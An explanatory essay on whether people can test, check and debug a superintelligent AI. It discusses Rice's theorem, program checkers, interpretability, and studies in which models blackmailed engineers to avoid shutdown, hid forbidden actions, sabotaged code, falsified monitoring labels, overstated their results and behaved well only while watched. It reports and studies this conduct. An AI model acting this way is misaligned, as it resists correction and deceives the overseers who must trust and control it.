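Trials don't help with actions that people can't test on a small scale or undo. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get AI safety right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can't learn anything from experiments before then. He expects a lot of useful feedback from small-scale models of the problem and from ordinary trial and error. He also rejects the idea that reducing the danger depends on one decisive act. AI could help through many smaller contributions, such as safety research, which people could judge one at a time.

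Christiano sees a gap in this feedback. Companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving the problem of controlling it, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions. Unlike a chemical, an AI might also recognize a trial and behave well until the trial is over.

### Three cases from 2026

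In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A single agent would have needed a little over two years to work the same number of hours. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in early October that nobody yet knew what the system did.

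Other biologists can look up DNA sequences and compare them with known systems without repeating the search, but finding out what the enzymes do in a cell requires laboratory work. More agents could suggest functions to test, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

There is also a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the system is real if they found it independently, but weaker evidence if one finding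 influenced the other. The agreement doesn't show what the system does in either case.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, and the human researchers then judged the results and rejected both. So experts could tell that work they hadn't done was not good enough. But they had already worked on the same questions, an advantage nobody would have on a question only a superintelligence had studied. The study also covered just two questions, and the agents were less capable researchers than their judges.

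The research group Epoch AI set a more measurable task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, but a checker could measure the gains instead of trusting the write-ups.

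The training methods were easier to judge than most plans, because researchers could measure the gain soon after running them. People might have to judge an investment or a public policy by its write-up alone for years.

### Options that people have no concepts for

Conitzer goes further than Wentworth and considers a superintelligence whose options fit human concepts badly, however carefully it explains them. In the ant analogy, humans serve the ants' interests as the ants understand them. The humans can tell the ants where to find food. But when a fungus attacks the colonies, the humans can't explain infectious disease, because ants can't understand it.

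If the humans may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can steer infected ants away from the nest but can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies die. In another story, the humans may do as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. An ant that checked whether the humans had killed the anteater would approve every time. The ants would be worse off than with no humans, and nobody could explain to them why.

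The analogy leaves out experiments, which people can run and ants can't. If some colonies got the drug and others didn't, an observer who knew nothing about fungi could still count the survivors. People have often relied on results like these to use medicines before they knew how the medicines worked. But a trial only helps if people can recognize a good outcome, and in some of Conitzer's cases they might not. In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want from space travel if they could understand it. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer, and if it doesn't, the ants couldn't use a trial to find out whether the council had chosen well.

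All of this assumes a gap like the one between people and ants. Conitzer also considers a milder possibility, in which a superintelligence understands each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. With a lot of effort and help, people could then still give useful input on its decisions. Conitzer doubts that the gap would stay that small, noting that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it. But for most of that century, physicists have tested the theory's predictions and engineers have built devices that rely on it.

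Christiano thinks it is very unclear how alien such an AI would be. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests that AIs may learn much of how to think by predicting what humans do, and may build most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that people would recognize as science. Human scientists could then examine the hypotheses and experiments that led to a proposal, even if they could never have come up with the proposal themselves.

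## Can people debug a system smarter than they are?

A checker can reject a wrong answer without knowing why the AI gave it. *Debugging* means finding and fixing the fault that caused the wrong answer, so that the system stops making that kind of mistake. People would want to debug a superintelligence because they would have no reliable way to check many of its plans and pieces of advice, and would have to depend on the system itself.

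Debugging usually takes five steps:

1. Notice a failure.
2. Reproduce it, by finding conditions under which it happens again.
3. Locate the cause.
4. Repair it.
5. Test again, to see whether the repair worked and whether it broke anything else.

Suppose a payroll program pays an employee twice. An accountant notices because she knows the employee's salary. A programmer runs the program on the same records, finds that it counts anyone with two addresses as two people, fixes the code, and reruns the payroll. The programmer wouldn't have looked for the bug if the accountant hadn't known the right amount, and nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer.

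### Noticing a failure

An answer that surprises people may be a mistake or a good idea they haven't had. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be very strong.

People can notice when a superhuman system fails if they have another way to learn the result. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program stronger than any professional. Another program had found a weakness in it, and Pelrine learned to exploit that weakness by slowly surrounding one of the Go program's groups of stones while playing elsewhere on the board. People didn't need to understand Go better than the program to see that it had failed, because the rules determine who won.

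Some failures are visible even when nobody knows the right answer. If an AI answers the same factual question in two incompatible ways, at least one answer is wrong. If it opens a file its instructions forbid, it has disobeyed them, whatever the task was. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

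Testing can still find faults in a very strong model, but it can't show that none are left. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on checking software, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing works well "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

The way people score a test also affects which faults they notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8 percent, which means they failed about one group in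 seven.

Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also knew all the answers. Testers who didn't know them could still have noticed when a model contradicted itself, but not when it gave the same wrong answer every time.

A general-purpose system can also do far more kinds of task than anyone can test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of solving an equation through a Latin poem. If tasks vary in ten ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are ten billion combinations. Burden argues testers should therefore measure the underlying abilities that predict how a system will behave on new tasks, instead of reporting its score on a fixed set.

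The number of copies determines how soon a rare fault appears. Suppose a fault affects one task in a billion and each copy does 1,000 tasks a day. One copy would take about 2,700 years on average to encounter the fault, but a million copies would typically encounter it within a day or so. Developers could test the system with a million copies before release, but they would still need a way to recognize one failure among a billion results.

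### Rice's theorem

A proof that covered every possible input would be better than any number of tests. But under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written, so it is still possible to check whether a program is under 100 lines long by counting the lines.

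The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose someone had a procedure that could determine whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". To find out whether a program X halts, they could apply the procedure to a new program that runs X without displaying its output and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if X halts, so the procedure would determine whether any given program halts, which no procedure can do.

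*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends the theorem to AIs that rewrite themselves, because whether a program will be safe after its next change is also a fact about what the program does. The paper concludes that people can certify a system as permanently safe only once its behavior has stopped changing.

The paper accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system by searching through everything it could do, although the search might take impossibly long. A system that changes itself could stop after each change and wait to be checked again. If it keeps working while it waits, people are relying on a version that hasn't been checked.

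The paper also makes a simpler argument about tests. Suppose testers plan to try inputs 1 to 1,000 this month and 1 to 2,000 next month. A system could behave well only on this month's inputs, then change itself to behave well on next month's, and so pass every test without ever being safe. Choosing the inputs at random would almost certainly expose this system, much as random vectors expose a wrong matrix product, but random tests would miss a system that misbehaves only when the input contains a particular secret phrase.

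Whether a real system has a hidden fault depends on that system, according to the paper. The theorem doesn't show that any particular AI is unsafe, or even that nobody can prove it safe.

### Systems designed to be provable

Developers can build a program from parts that make a proof possible, rather than accept an arbitrary program and then look for a proof. Similarly, a customer can insist on programs whose loops all run a fixed number of times. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI this way, starting from a few components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

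Halting is the easiest example. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. If developers run the network in a loop until it produces a certain output, as they often do with AI agents, the loop might run forever. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that the loop stops.

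A program that always halts can still do harm. If its inputs have a fixed length, people could in principle try all of them, but even 40 characters of text at 8 bits each have more than 10^96 possible values. The preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a guarantee that requires less computation. A filter checks each output and replaces any that fails its test with a fixed, acceptable one. No output that fails the test can reach the user, however the network works inside.

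For instance, a filter can keep a network's estimate of the probability that a picture shows a cat between 0 and 1, but the estimate may still be badly wrong. To filter medical or political advice, someone would have to write a program that recognizes harmful advice, which requires knowing what makes advice harmful. Melo and colleagues also name this as the main difficulty.

The unverifiability paper objects that a proof about one fixed machine doesn't cover what the machine might turn itself into. This is a good reason not to let a proven system rewrite itself freely. The paper describes several such restrictions and their drawbacks. Developers could allow only a small set of changes, but this limits how much the system can improve. They could make the AI attach a safety proof to every action, but then it couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or complicated for the verifier.

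Proofs about ordinary software have also taken a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line piece of a compiler whose proof ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. AI is reducing this work, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale.

### Program checkers

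In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan found a way to use a program safely without debugging it first. Their *program checker* tests each answer as the program gives it. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, the checker runs the program on several other, related inputs. An answer that passes has a high probability of being right, but the check doesn't guarantee the program's other answers.

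One of their checkers, which Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* describes, is for programs that compare networks of points and lines. Two networks match if relabeling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the program reports that networks G and H do not match. The checker then runs the following test:

1. It secretly flips a coin to choose G or H.
2. It shuffles the labels on the chosen network.
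3. It asks the program whether the shuffled network matches G.

If G and H are different, a correct program will always answer "yes" when the checker chose G and "no" when it chose H. If they match, the shuffled network doesn't show which one it came from, so the program's answer will disagree with the coin half the time. After 20 rounds, a false report that the networks are different has about a one in a million chance of passing. If the program instead reports that G and H match, the checker asks it more questions to pair up their points, then confirms the pairing directly.

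The hardest questions in PSPACE have quick checkers too. A program that answers these questions correctly can also act as the prover in an interactive proof, so checking it doesn't require a more powerful prover.

Other methods have the program supply a certificate. In an example from *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a sorting program also reports each number's original position. If it sorts 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30, it reports positions 2, 3 and 1. A short validator checks that the numbers are in order, that each one matches the input number at the reported position, and that no position appears twice. The same validator works for any sorting program, and it is simple enough that researchers have formally proved it correct.

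These methods detect failures automatically, so they can also help with debugging, which *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, by Wasserman and Blum, discusses. But a checker that rejects an answer doesn't supply the right one or repair the program. It also requires a precise definition of a right answer.

### Reproducing a failure and finding its cause

Once people have noticed a failure, an AI is in some ways easier to investigate than a person, because developers can restore the state it was in and run thousands of copies from that point. If a failure happens in one run out of 1,000, then 5,000 runs have more than a 99 percent chance of reproducing it. Parallel copies therefore help with debugging. Superhuman ability makes the investigation harder, though, if the AI can recognize that it is being investigated and behave well until the investigation ends.

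The payroll programmer read the code to find the cause. But a neural network consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody chose any of them for a purpose a reader could look up. Researchers can still look for causes in the training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: training meant to make the models well-behaved might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, training for other abilities might have done so, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that a gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted by itself, using tools such as email.

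Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers could reach this explanation without reading the network's internal numbers, partly because they could recognize blackmail when they saw it.

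### What interpretability can add

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens, a tool that shows the concepts a model represents partway through its work. It is based on how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect its output. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country directly north of Spain, such a tool might show "France" before the model answers "Paris". The new version reveals these intermediate steps more reliably, although they present it as a preliminary result.

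Tools like this can help explain a failure. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such failures often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking". Its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

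Researchers are still far from reading a network the way a programmer reads code. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks completely but now prioritizes research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Current tools can show that a model is representing a certain concept, but if they find no sign of a harmful plan, one may still exist in a form they can't detect. This would be a bigger problem with a superintelligence that used concepts people have no words for.

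In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that even good interpretability tools might not help much with repairs. Developers could learn that a model is planning to kill people without learning how to build an equally powerful model that isn't. And if they train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano agrees that interpretability is hard but thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about it. In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", he writes that objections to one way of using these tools don't rule out better ways that researchers may find later.

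### Repairing the fault and testing again

Developers fix a neural network by training it further, since they can't usually fix it by rewriting one faulty line. Further training changes many of the network's numbers at once and can have unexpected effects.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the tests Claude had failed. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

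Training on cases like the tests did not improve the results of separate automated audits for other kinds of misbehavior, though it had looked like a successful repair. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like these and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a model without that training.

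The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the earlier repair on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it produced the best overall results on an audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, also helped in situations the documents didn't describe.

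Rerunning the case that failed is a good first test of a repair to the payroll program. An AI that passes the case it once failed may have learned only how to handle that case. Developers also need tests that are unlike anything in the repair training, and if they train the AI on those tests, the results are no longer evidence that the repair works on unfamiliar cases.

Repairs that carry over to new situations are still hard to find. Seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Go programs have had a similar problem. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against attacks like the one Pelrine used, and newly trained attackers could still beat all three.

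AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures and called the results early positive signals. It cautioned that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and that it hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. If a million copies each suggested a repair and developers chose the one with the best test score, they might get a repair that exploits a flaw in the test.

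### When there is no second attempt

All five steps assume that people are still in control after the failure. Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because this may not be true of the failure that matters most. In MIRI's version of "AGI Ruin", he writes that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. But they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, he argues, so once a system is powerful enough to do that, they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

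Yudkowsky also doubts that failures in weaker systems will be a good guide to failures in stronger ones. An AI has no reason to seriously consider a takeover until it could succeed, so that problem may first appear in a system that is already dangerous. Other problems may come back after developers suppress them in a weaker system. He thinks many of these problems could appear at once after a sudden jump in ability. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but eventually produced people who invented contraception.

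Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects people to learn a lot beforehand. Yudkowsky expects some AIs to hide their problems by pretending to be aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. In his view, solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, which hardly matter if deception remains unsolved.

Christiano also expects developers to keep training AIs as their abilities gradually increase, so no fix has to keep working across one enormous jump in ability. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for this training than natural selection, because developers can choose which traits to encourage. In his view, people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, though this might not hold at levels of ability far beyond today's humans.

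Recent evidence supports parts of both views. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from the summer of 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. People noticed these serious failures and could study them, as Christiano expected. But the blackmail tests show that a repair can remove a symptom and leave the wider problem, as Yudkowsky feared. All of these models are much weaker than a superintelligence, so a repair's success on them doesn't show whether it would work on a superintelligence.

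The number of copies affects how much harm a fault does before anyone can respond. If developers release a million copies at once, all of them have the same fault, and many may act on it before people notice the first failure. Starting with a few copies gives people more time to find ordinary faults. This doesn't help if the AI behaves well only until there are many copies, or if one copy is enough to cause a disaster.
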